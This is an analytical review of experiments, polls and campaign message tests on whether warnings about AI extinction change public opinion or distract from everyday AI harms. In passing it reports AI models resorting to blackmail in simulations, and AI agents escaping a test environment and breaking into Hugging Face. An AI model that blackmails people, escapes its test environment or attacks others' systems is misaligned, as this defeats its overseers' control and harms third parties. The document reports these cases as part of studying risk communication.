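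The headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's four-point range.

Six of the seven results for immediate harms are positive. They would be negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The largest effect on capability, in the first experiment, is clearly significant. In that experiment, people who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, perhaps because the headlines made AI seem powerful or dangerous in general.

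The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. With an adjusted *p*-value of 0.051 this just misses the usual threshold, but a result of 0.051 is hardly weaker evidence than one of 0.049. The better reason to doubt it is that the effect had disappeared by the third experiment. A simple average of the two is

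(−0.42 + 0.11) / 2 ≈ −0.16

and the published *p*-values imply a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. The true effect could therefore be zero or a fall of up to about 0.36 points, which is 4% of the scale.

Also, if the true effect had been the same in both experiments, a gap this large between their results would occur only about once in a hundred pairs of experiments. The second experiment included British respondents, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, whereas people in the third rated all of them. Either difference might have contributed to the gap. Misinformation might also seem minor just after someone reads five headlines about the end of humanity, without seeming any less likely. That would fit the second experiment, where the rated likelihood of immediate harms rose while their rated impact fell, although neither change was significant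 after adjustment.

#### Which danger worried people more

In the third experiment, people in every group, including those who had read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and thought immediate harms were more likely. However, the likelihood question covered only the next ten years. This favored immediate harms, because someone who expected a catastrophe in 2060 should have given it a low rating.

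People rated the *impact* of the two kinds of harm about equally, even though extinction would be far worse than biased hiring software. Perhaps they found it hard to judge how bad an outcome would be separately from how likely it was. A ten-point scale also leaves little room to rate anything much higher than a serious everyday harm. In either case, these ratings are a poor guide to how people would choose between the two.

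#### Why ratings can't settle the dispute

A respondent can give every danger a 9 out of 10, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Concern about two dangers can therefore rise together in a survey even while one loses news coverage to the other. Rankings would be a better test because they force people to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some respondents to rank the dangers, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

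Their comparison also leaves out the most plausible form of distraction, the one critics fear, in which stories about extinction replace stories about bias. The control group read no headlines, so the experiment measured the effect of adding extinction stories to what people already knew. If a story about bias would have made readers more concerned about it, running an extinction story in its place prevents that increase, even if the extinction story has no effect on their views about bias. To measure this loss, researchers would have to compare the extinction group with the group that read about immediate harms.

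The experiments are still good evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which people who start worrying about extinction stop caring about anything else. To find out whether talk of extinction crowds out other subjects in politics and the media, researchers would need records of news coverage, legislation and research funding.

### Longer warnings

Five headlines are less exposure than a book or a film. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages to read. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects public perceptions, for example by writing that nobody understands how AI models "think" instead of that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. They analyzed answers that 815 Americans with no background in computer science gave before and after reading.

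Four groups read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, in either humanlike or plain wording. The fifth group (97 people) read a packet that Hou and colleagues named "Doomsday". It contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations where AI models resorted to blackmail. The researchers included this group to check whether one reading session could change opinions at all.

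After reading about chatbots, people rated AI's effect on society 0.13 points more positively on a five-point scale, whether or not the text used humanlike wording. When the researchers combined the results for the two subjects, they found evidence against a meaningful effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, and the thirteenth was inconclusive.

The Doomsday packet made people more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had an effect than if it had none. The Bayes factor was 37 for safety testing and 0.68 for fear of losing control over AI, which is too close to 1 to favor either hypothesis.

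Those figures come from changes within the Doomsday group. Because the packets were randomly assigned, we can also compare these changes with the average change among people who read neutral packets.

| Outcome (five-point scales) | Before Doomsday | After Doomsday | Change | Change after neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
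| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

In the last row, the before and after scores can't be compared directly because Hou and colleagues changed the questions. Beforehand they asked, for instance, whether people might come to rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they asked whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off, which is a much stronger claim. The groups therefore have to be compared with each other. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least, and only slightly, in the Doomsday group, which had read three articles about dangerous AI. The gap is 0.41 points, or 0.21 if we compare the Doomsday group only with people who read about chatbots, the closer subject. The articles probably did increase fear of losing control, but this design can't show by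 how much.

The questions about safety testing also changed between the two surveys, while the question about society stayed the same. For both, the difference from the neutral groups is about half a point, or an eighth of the scale's length, which Hou and colleagues had chosen as their standard for a small but meaningful effect.

It is unclear whether the material on extinction changed people's views, because the packet also covered false information online, AI models that blackmail their users, and the personal story of Hinton's career change. The researchers also didn't ask participants how likely they thought AI was to cause extinction. A participant could have concluded that AI is bad for society because chatbots lie, and still have considered extinction absurd.

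#### One sentence about the end of humanity

In an earlier experiment, a one-sentence warning about AI did not significantly change people's support for it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 survey of 1,936 US adults. Some read a sentence, which the researchers called the "Pandora's box" frame, saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Their support for AI averaged 2.41 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.50 for people who read neither this sentence nor one about AI's benefits.

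Pictures of the Terminator and another film villain had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the pictures together with the warning. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had read that AI is sometimes described as computers "being able to think for themselves", a phrase that Rethink Priorities suspected made people think of hostile machines. The control group may therefore have been a little alarmed already. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, so it is mostly of historical interest.

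#### Fear, hope and support for regulation

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment that Johanna ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) She tested full articles about AI catastrophe on 1,200 Americans. All three versions explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it escapes control. One focused on the danger, another focused on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. A control group read no article.

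The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. After reading it, 9% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group. It also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the three groups did not differ significantly. Those readers were also more likely to think that regulation would work, and they found their article more credible. This is roughly what one would expect from research on fear appeals, since the hopeful article described a response as well as a threat.

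These results conflict with Menon and Zhang's finding that warnings of job loss didn't change policy preferences, possibly because regulating a dangerous product is a more obvious response to catastrophe than a basic income is to unemployment. But Johanna asks readers to treat her results with caution. She tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing her statistical methods. She also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone might explain the hopeful article's success. Her conclusion that fear and perceived effectiveness produced the changes is weaker still, because she couldn't randomly assign either one and people reported both after reading.

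### Arguments and counterarguments

Articles such as these mix arguments with stories and quotations. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an attempt by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, to test the arguments on their own. The group polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Respondents gave the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave their probability again.

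In the largest round, 65% of the 500 respondents gave the same answer twice, 20% (about 100 people) raised it and 15% (about 75) lowered it. The average answer rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%, and the starting median was 11%. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The arguments may have had a small effect, but it is barely distinguishable from noise in this poll.

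Some of the noise came from the way people entered their answers. Those using a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because they couldn't remember where they had put it before. Those choosing from ranges gave lower probabilities from the start, possibly because two of the options, "less than 1%" and "1–5%", made low answers seem normal.

#### Adding the other side

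In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their probability estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, people's estimates rose overall. AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, and 40 is a small sample, but the reversal suggests that a one-sided text will seem more persuasive in an experiment than in a newspaper that also quotes a skeptic.

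A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument. An objection is presumably more persuasive when nobody answers it, so objections should weaken a case less in a live debate, or in a book long enough to answer them, than in a printed list.

#### When experts lower the estimate

Of the eleven arguments, the appeal to expert opinion did the least to raise people's estimates of the risk. This surprised AI Impacts, since people who warn about AI often cite experts. The same reader's explanation was that the argument gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction. The median respondent had started at 11%, so most respondents were already more worried than the experts in the example and could reasonably lower their estimates after reading it.

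If that is right, the problem comes from giving a probability rather than from citing experts. A campaign that tells the public about AI researchers' median estimate of 5% may alarm people who thought the risk was zero and reassure everyone who had guessed higher. The *Statement on AI Risk* avoids this problem because it cites experts without giving a probability.

The arguments that raised probability estimates most were about familiar human problems getting out of hand, such as people using powerful tools for bad ends or events moving too fast to control. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent ranked lower. Both kinds end in the same catastrophe, so an argument may be more persuasive when the catastrophe grows out of problems people already recognize. But with 500 people divided among eleven arguments, each was tested on only about 45 people, and another poll could easily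 produce a different order.

#### A compelling argument about music

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the probability of doom.

Respondents may have been judging how clear the argument was or whether they agreed with it, and most people can agree that AI will make music. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

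### An hour with an author

Nate Soares moved his Harvard audience considerably further than these short texts moved AI Impacts' respondents. The audience's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose by about 6 percentage points during the event that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13. The objections, which Soares was there to answer, evidently did not reverse the effect as they had in the AI Impacts poll.

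The change depended on how much people already knew about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These averages are less precise than they look. Kestin and Soares asked people to choose one of seven ranges and counted each answer as the middle of its range, so moving up from "40–60%" to "60–80%" counts as 20 points. Nine of the 15 newcomers raised their estimates, and nine moves of 20 points would produce the average of 12. Two of the ten experts each moving down 20 points would produce the experts' average of −4. Two people are too few to show that experts became less worried, though none became more worried.

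The newcomers also grew more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. The share of the audience who *strongly* agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, although nearly everyone had already agreed to some degree.

#### What else could explain the rise

Self-selection matters most for the newcomers, who knew little about the arguments but already thought catastrophe about as likely as the rest of the audience did. People equally unfamiliar with the arguments who had never thought of attending might have reacted very differently.

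Some people also dropped out of the study. Of 129 who answered the first survey, 40 did not answer the second. If they had all kept their original estimates, the average rise for the 129 would have been

6.4 × 89 / 129 ≈ 4.4 points

instead of 6.4. If some of them left early because the talk annoyed them, the true figure could be lower still.

Demand effects are another possible explanation. They occur when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, and the point was almost certainly obvious to this audience.

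Sending a randomly chosen control group to a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers change when people see a question twice. Kestin and Soares could also have addressed demand effects by giving a third group an equally forceful talk against Soares's position. The AI Impacts polls had no comparable group either, since even the argument about music came with an announcement that AI might threaten humanity.

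Soares was both the speaker and one of the study's two authors. He also runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the public to accept the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper discloses most of its weaknesses, and his stake in the result doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it may have affected which figures were emphasized. The abstract reports that the median rose from 50% to 70% but omits the much smaller rise in the average.

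Advocacy groups have run similar studies of news coverage. *AI x-risk in the news*, from one such group, the Existential Risk Observatory, describes surveys in which people rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing a news item about AI and extinction. For an item from *The Economist*, median concern rose by more than 2.5 points, much more than in Hoes and Gilardi's randomized experiments. The items themselves may explain part of the gap, but demand effects should also be stronger when people answer the same question twice with an obvious message in between.

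#### Why the experts stayed put

The Harvard experts' answers are not surprising, because people who know the arguments well have less to learn from hearing them again. But Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, got a similar result from people who work on AI, many of whom did not know the arguments. He surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students, and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk.

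Readers of the warnings became slightly but not significantly more concerned, and they reacted much like people who had read the *WIRED* article. Russell's text got the best ratings. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from a graph.

Field concludes that AI experts hold one of two stable views, seeing AI either as a tool that people control or as an agent that they may not be able to control, and that they don't easily switch. His sample is too small to establish this. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each text. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

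2.8 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.84

standard deviations, which is about three times the average effect of a fear appeal. A text could have influenced these experts as much as most successful health campaigns influence their audiences, and Field would probably have missed it.

### After the survey ends

All of these researchers measured opinions within minutes of the message. Doom narratives are supposed to affect opinions for much longer, because a treaty or an election may be years away.

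Studies of other political subjects suggest that much of the effect would fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested how well an AI could persuade British adults on political issues in conversations averaging nine minutes. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. If the Harvard audience's 6.4-point rise faded at the same rate, about 2.3 to 2.7 points would be left by mid-April.

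This is only an illustration, because an AI conversation about politics is very different from a public lecture about extinction. But the Harvard results weakly suggest the same thing. People with a great deal of familiarity had presumably met these arguments before. If the arguments had a large and lasting effect, we might expect them to have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, but they did not. Self-selection could also explain this, since newcomers with low estimates had little reason to come. Kestin and Soares collected no names or contact details, so they have no obvious way to survey the same people again.

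Evidence about behavior is just as scarce. People who read Johanna's frightening or hopeful articles were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk about AI risk in the next six months, but she did not check whether they did. In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article gives no results for either.

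Researchers could fill both gaps with one experiment, if it were large enough. Suppose that 10% of a control group would sign a real petition a month later, and that reading about extinction would raise this to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group at the end of the month. If a third of the participants dropped out before then, each group would have to start with about 2,700. An experiment with three groups, one reading about extinction, one reading about immediate harms, and a control group, would therefore need about 8,000 people.

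## Message tests by campaign groups and their audiences

Most campaigns can't pay for an experiment with 8,000 people and wait a month for the results, so they run message tests instead. Three organizations have recently published tests of how to talk about AI. All three advise against opening with extinction, but they measured different things, and only one compared extinction messages with messages about everyday harm.

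### Eighteen messages in competition

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* compares messages about AI to find which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels on October 20 and 21, 2025.

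Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, forces people to choose between messages, as a ranking does. It is also efficient, because the two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving out only the one between the two messages not chosen.

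Suppose 100 people see the same four messages. (These numbers are invented.)

| Message | Chosen as "most" | Chosen as "least" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 20 | 30 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

The simplest score is the number of "most" choices minus the number of "least" choices, divided by the number of times the message appeared. For the jobs message, that is (40 − 10) / 100 = 0.30. The four scores always add up to zero because respondents choose one "most" and one "least" in every question.

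In the real survey, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each, or 15,945 in all. Each message therefore appeared about

15,945 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,543

times. With that many appearances, chance would move a score of this kind by only about 0.02 in either direction, or somewhat more because the same people answered repeatedly. For the sample as a whole, then, luck is an unlikely explanation for any large gap between messages.

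| Theme | Overall result | Where it did especially well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second, with little difference between its three messages | People aged 65 and over, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Third | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often "least" than "most" | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often "least" than "most" | Ages 35 to 44 |
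| Existential risk | Last | Ages 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth |

Children's safety also appealed to people without children, who ranked it second. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest "across all demographics", but it placed fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal for a body that would train people to talk to the public about AI, repeats the claim that extinction did worst in every demographic group, although its author also notes that the claim comes from a single report arguing for one strategy.

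### What last place means

A MaxDiff score shows how a message did against the others tested, but not whether it works. If 5% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 12% after a message about jobs and 10% after one about extinction, the extinction message would rank below the jobs message but still double the number of signatures. It is also possible that none of the 18 messages would produce any extra signatures, and without a control group there is no way to tell these two cases apart.

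Other studies suggest that extinction messages have some effect. In Johanna's randomized experiment, articles about AI catastrophe increased support for a federal regulator. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, and 79% reported being more concerned afterwards. That figure is surely too high, because Wilson had no control group, recruited 20 of the participants from friends and family, and offered three answers for "more concerned" but only one for "less". A study without these flaws could still find that extinction texts raise concern, even though MaxDiff ranked them last, because MaxDiff only compares messages with each other.

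Averaging also hides disagreement. A message that 40 people in 100 find the most compelling and 40 find the least compelling scores zero, the same as a message nobody picks for either. The first is far more useful to someone organizing a petition, because the 40 enthusiasts might sign and the other 60 can ignore it. Existential risk could be divisive in this way, and its average score wouldn't show it.

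Respondents were also predicting what would move them, and nobody checked whether they then did anything. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe give reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs, in particular. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and they tended to think retraining was their own responsibility. This fits Menon and Zhang's finding that warnings of job loss raised concern without changing policy preferences. Jobs may therefore be a poor theme for getting people to contact a politician, even if it is the one they find most compelling.

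#### Three sentences per theme

Each theme's score depends on three messages, so a single bad one can lower it sharply. One mental health message was a very short story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It scored low enough to bring the whole theme below zero, while the other two mental health messages averaged about zero.

Extinction may have been at a further disadvantage because the messages were so short. Most people can easily imagine losing a job, but many don't see how software could kill everyone, and a sentence or two leaves no room to explain. The format was fair in that every theme got the same space, but the results don't show how a film or a long article would have done.

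Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that tangible dangers score higher than abstract ones. Weapons of mass destruction ranked third, which complicates this conclusion. An attack with such a weapon would be a catastrophe, but few Americans have any experience of them. Yet the theme scored higher than inequality and mental health, which are everyday concerns. The paper suggests that tense world events raised its score. Another possibility is that people more easily accept the idea of a catastrophe that other people cause with AI than one that AI causes by itself. The results of AI Impacts' poll of arguments were consistent with this second explanation.

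The ranking also depends on which dangers the researchers chose to include. When Clearer Thinking, which publishes studies and tools about reasoning, had people rate 16 concerns about AI, the top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. None of these was among the six themes in the MaxDiff test, so any of them might have ranked above jobs.

#### Who ran the test

Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Organizations like these have an interest in concluding that AI policy needs a public campaign and that campaigns need message research. But they have no obvious interest in making warnings about extinction look unpersuasive, and the authors take that danger seriously.

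### Two audiences to start with

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that a campaign start with two groups, since they don't think it has to win over everyone. The Seismic Foundation identified these groups in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

Respondents placed themselves on 15 scales, each running between two opposing statements. The researchers used principal component analysis to combine answers that tended to go together into a smaller number of broad attitudes, then sorted people with similar attitudes into 20 segments. They picked out five segments of civically active people who were either concerned about AI or worked in jobs exposed to it. The paper concentrates on two of these.

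"Tech-Positive Urbanites" mostly have mid-level white-collar jobs, often technical. They see AI largely through its effect on their own work, and they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians" tend to be richer, slightly older and socially progressive. They follow the news, vote and sign petitions. They feel fairly secure in their own jobs but worry about society, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any segment.

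Grouping people by attitude makes sense because age, sex and income are poor predictors of who worries; Clearer Thinking's statistical model, for example, explained only 8% of the variation in concern about AI. But the segments and the message ranking come from different surveys, so the advice to approach these groups with messages about jobs and children is partly guesswork. That advice seems safer for the Urbanites than for the World Guardians, who worry most about AI making decisions in war (57%) and politics (54%). People who already think about threats to society as a whole might be more open than average to a message about extinction.

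These segments also contain people who were already politically active. Reaching them could produce more petitions and letters without making AI matter to anyone who doesn't usually take part in politics.

### Turning a dial

Engagious, an American focus group firm, tested whole speeches instead of single sentences. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of research, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

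In a dial test, participants turn a dial or move a slider as they listen, up when they approve and down when they disapprove. Software averages the settings second by second, so researchers can find the phrase at which a group lost interest. They then ask participants to explain their reactions. This is a good way to improve a script because it shows which parts fail.

In the July script, the main reason for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified.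 Catastrophe had sounded like speculation in July, but it now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

Engagious recommends a script in four steps:

1. Present harms, such as lost jobs, data centers, damage to children and loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face break-in, as a sign of what is starting to happen.
3. Future dangers, from people using AI to cause a catastrophe or seize power to AI threatening humanity by itself.
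4. Specific rules, such as government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

This order introduces extinction only after the audience has agreed with the speaker about something familiar and heard about a real event. The outline also gives the audience a way to respond, which research on fear appeals suggests should help. It includes no years and indicates time only by moving from present to emerging to future problems.

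People's responses also depended on the details of the remedy. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation" in general, because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. Some conservative men worried that the United States would restrain itself while China did not, and most of these men favored a binding international agreement.

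#### How far to trust the second round

Engagious publishes no scores or group sizes, but focus groups are usually small. Suppose each had ten people, dials ran from 0 to 100, and individual settings had a standard deviation of 20 points. The margin of error for a difference between two groups would be

1.96 × 20 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 18

points, so liberals and conservatives could differ a good deal by chance alone.

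The August script differed from the July one in more than the Hugging Face story. It dropped the executives' warnings, so conservatives may have responded better partly because they no longer had to trust Musk or Altman. It also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have weakened that objection. And it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly with people who use AI themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. No group heard the July script again in August for comparison.

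The order is also untested. Before the research began, Engagious expected that it would need to start with present harms. It reports no trial of a script that started with catastrophe, so a speech that opened with the break-in might have done just as well.

Engagious also tested an optimistic speech against regulation, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. The firm itself said the speech contained many weak arguments, and a well-funded industry campaign would presumably find better ones.

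The effect of the break-in is not surprising, because a real event counters the objection that the danger is imaginary, and listeners don't have to trust the person who describes it. But they can still conclude too much from it. The break-in shows that AI agents can get out of a test and attack other people's computers. Whether AI could kill everyone is a much larger question, and a good speaker can make that gap hard to notice.

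### Fear as a misconception

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to present social issues, opposes catastrophe stories for a different reason from Trippenbach and colleagues, who think extinction is a real danger but a poor message. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) attributes fear of extinction to the misconception that AI is an intelligent being outside human control.

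FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, explain that it isn't conscious, and point to the people who design and use it. It then recommends talking about justice, with examples such as biased data sending more police to Black neighborhoods. It advises against portraying AI as unstoppable or as having intentions of its own. The toolkit calls both "techno-dystopia" and "techno-optimism" unproductive storylines because they hide the human choices behind AI.

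FrameWorks Institute's research includes three randomized survey experiments with 7,867 US adults, conducted between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants answered questions after reading a short message or, in the control group, no message. The control group makes this research stronger evidence of cause and effect than the work of the other two organizations. The effects were small, mostly between 2% and 7%. For example, describing AI as an "echo" of the interests of powerful people produced a 6.5% increase in agreement that biased generative AI causes harm. Describing it as an echo of society's biases, without mentioning power, raised agreement by only 1.75%, which was not statistically significant.

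But none of the messages was about extinction, so these experiments can't show that bias is a more persuasive subject than extinction. The graphs FrameWorks presents in support of its advice show whether people understood that AI can be biased and needs human involvement. The surveys also asked about support for regulation, but none of these graphs shows a change in it. FrameWorks bases its claim that its definitions calm existential fears mainly on interviews and on six focus groups of six people each. Some participants who had said that AI might one day take over seemed reassured to hear that it has no consciousness.

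That reassurance doesn't answer the argument they had been worried about. Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on what an AI can do and what goals it pursues, and an AI could pursue a goal without being aware of anything. FrameWorks has found a way either to clear up a mistake or to make people less worried about a real danger, depending on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right. A survey can measure the change in opinion but can't determine whether they are right.

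FrameWorks' advice also conflicts with the other evidence. Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms made almost no difference to people's opinions, so avoiding words like "thinks" may achieve little. And the most effective part of Engagious' script was a story about AI agents escaping, hacking and deceiving, which used the kind of language FrameWorks tells advocates to avoid.

### The case for saying it plainly

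Nate Soares thinks that people who fear extinction from AI should say so, and that hiding that fear behind smaller worries does harm. He explained why in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published a few months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so if people mention extinction as though it were embarrassing, others will treat it that way. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that this could begin within three years.

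Soares also argues that a mild proposal undermines an extreme warning. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. He reasons that someone who believed everyone was about to die would hardly ask for an annual report, so politicians looked for another motive. He quotes Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who discussed AI regulation in terms of competition with China and protection for established companies.

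His most important point is that a message can do well in a test and still not lead to a halt in AI development. A campaign about jobs might win help for laid-off workers, and one about children might win age limits for chatbots, but neither would stop a company from building a superintelligence. If only a halt can prevent extinction, such messages won't prevent it, however popular they are.

We can put this in numbers. Let the value of a message be the chance that it leads to a policy multiplied by the share of extinction risk that the policy would remove. Suppose an everyday message has a 40% chance of producing a law that removes 1% of the risk, while a plain message has a 5% chance of producing a treaty that removes half of it:

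everyday: 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004

plain: 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025

The plain message would then be about six times as valuable, even though it would be only one-eighth as likely to succeed. MaxDiff can help estimate the first number in each line but not the second.

#### Praise from generals and economists

Soares's evidence that plain speaking works comes mostly from advance readers of his book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. The economist Ben Bernanke and others they reached through distant acquaintances also responded well.

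These readers were unusual in agreeing to look at a book about extinction at all. Soares also acknowledges that famous people seldom replied to emails sent without an introduction, that most elected officials declined to comment, and that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Their refusal suggests that politicians still thought being associated with the message could hurt them.

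The evidence from SB 1047 is also inconclusive. One of the bill's drafters, a friend of Soares, drew the opposite lesson from him, that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been weaker. Soares concedes that each of them could interpret the veto to fit what they already believed. The friend was later surprised by how strong the book's endorsements were, but pointed out that a bold approach that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

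It is also hard to separate the effect of what Soares's speakers say from the effect of how they say it. Soares insists that by courage he means content, not tone. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* suggested that not seeming ashamed is mostly a special case of being confident, which helps a speaker on any subject. A confident speech about chatbots and children might impress an official as much as one about AI danger.

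### The reply from everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that rules on jobs and chatbots are not enough, but they argue that governments won't act against the industry's wishes until the public cares about AI, and that laws prompted by everyday harms can also reduce larger ones. Their example is teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. A government that responded with compulsory safety testing, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers would already have much of what it needs to control more dangerous systems.

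In the calculation above, this means that the everyday law might remove much more than 1% of the risk. If it removed 10%, its value would be 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, and the everyday message would be the better choice. The two messages have equal value at 6.25%. A large part of the dispute is therefore about policy, particularly whether audits and liability would do much to stop a superintelligence. Someone who thinks that only a worldwide ban could work will put the law's effect on the risk near zero, and no message test should change that estimate.

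Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this spillover may not happen. They compare it to environmental politics, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one broad agenda, but they call the comparison a guide to thinking, not a prediction. A campaign about chatbots could end with parental controls, and the public might then feel the government had dealt with the problem. Companies could also portray the campaign as a moral panic.

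Google searches provide some evidence about behavior. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 extinction statement appeared but stayed rare, and searches for "AI regulation" remained near zero. In August 2025, coverage of Adam Raine's suicide brought a large jump in searches for "AI suicide", and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. This suggests that one death can arouse more interest in regulation than a warning that billions could die. But people also search for whatever is in the news, and officials were discussing new rules for chatbots at the same time. Searches also don't show what sort of regulation people want.

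#### Different listeners

Differences in audience explain part of the disagreement. Soares mostly describes officials, security experts and other prominent people, who had time for a long argument and could act on it. The MaxDiff respondents were ordinary Americans reading a sentence or two. A plain warning could work well in a senator's office and badly in an online advertisement, and a campaign could use a different message in each.

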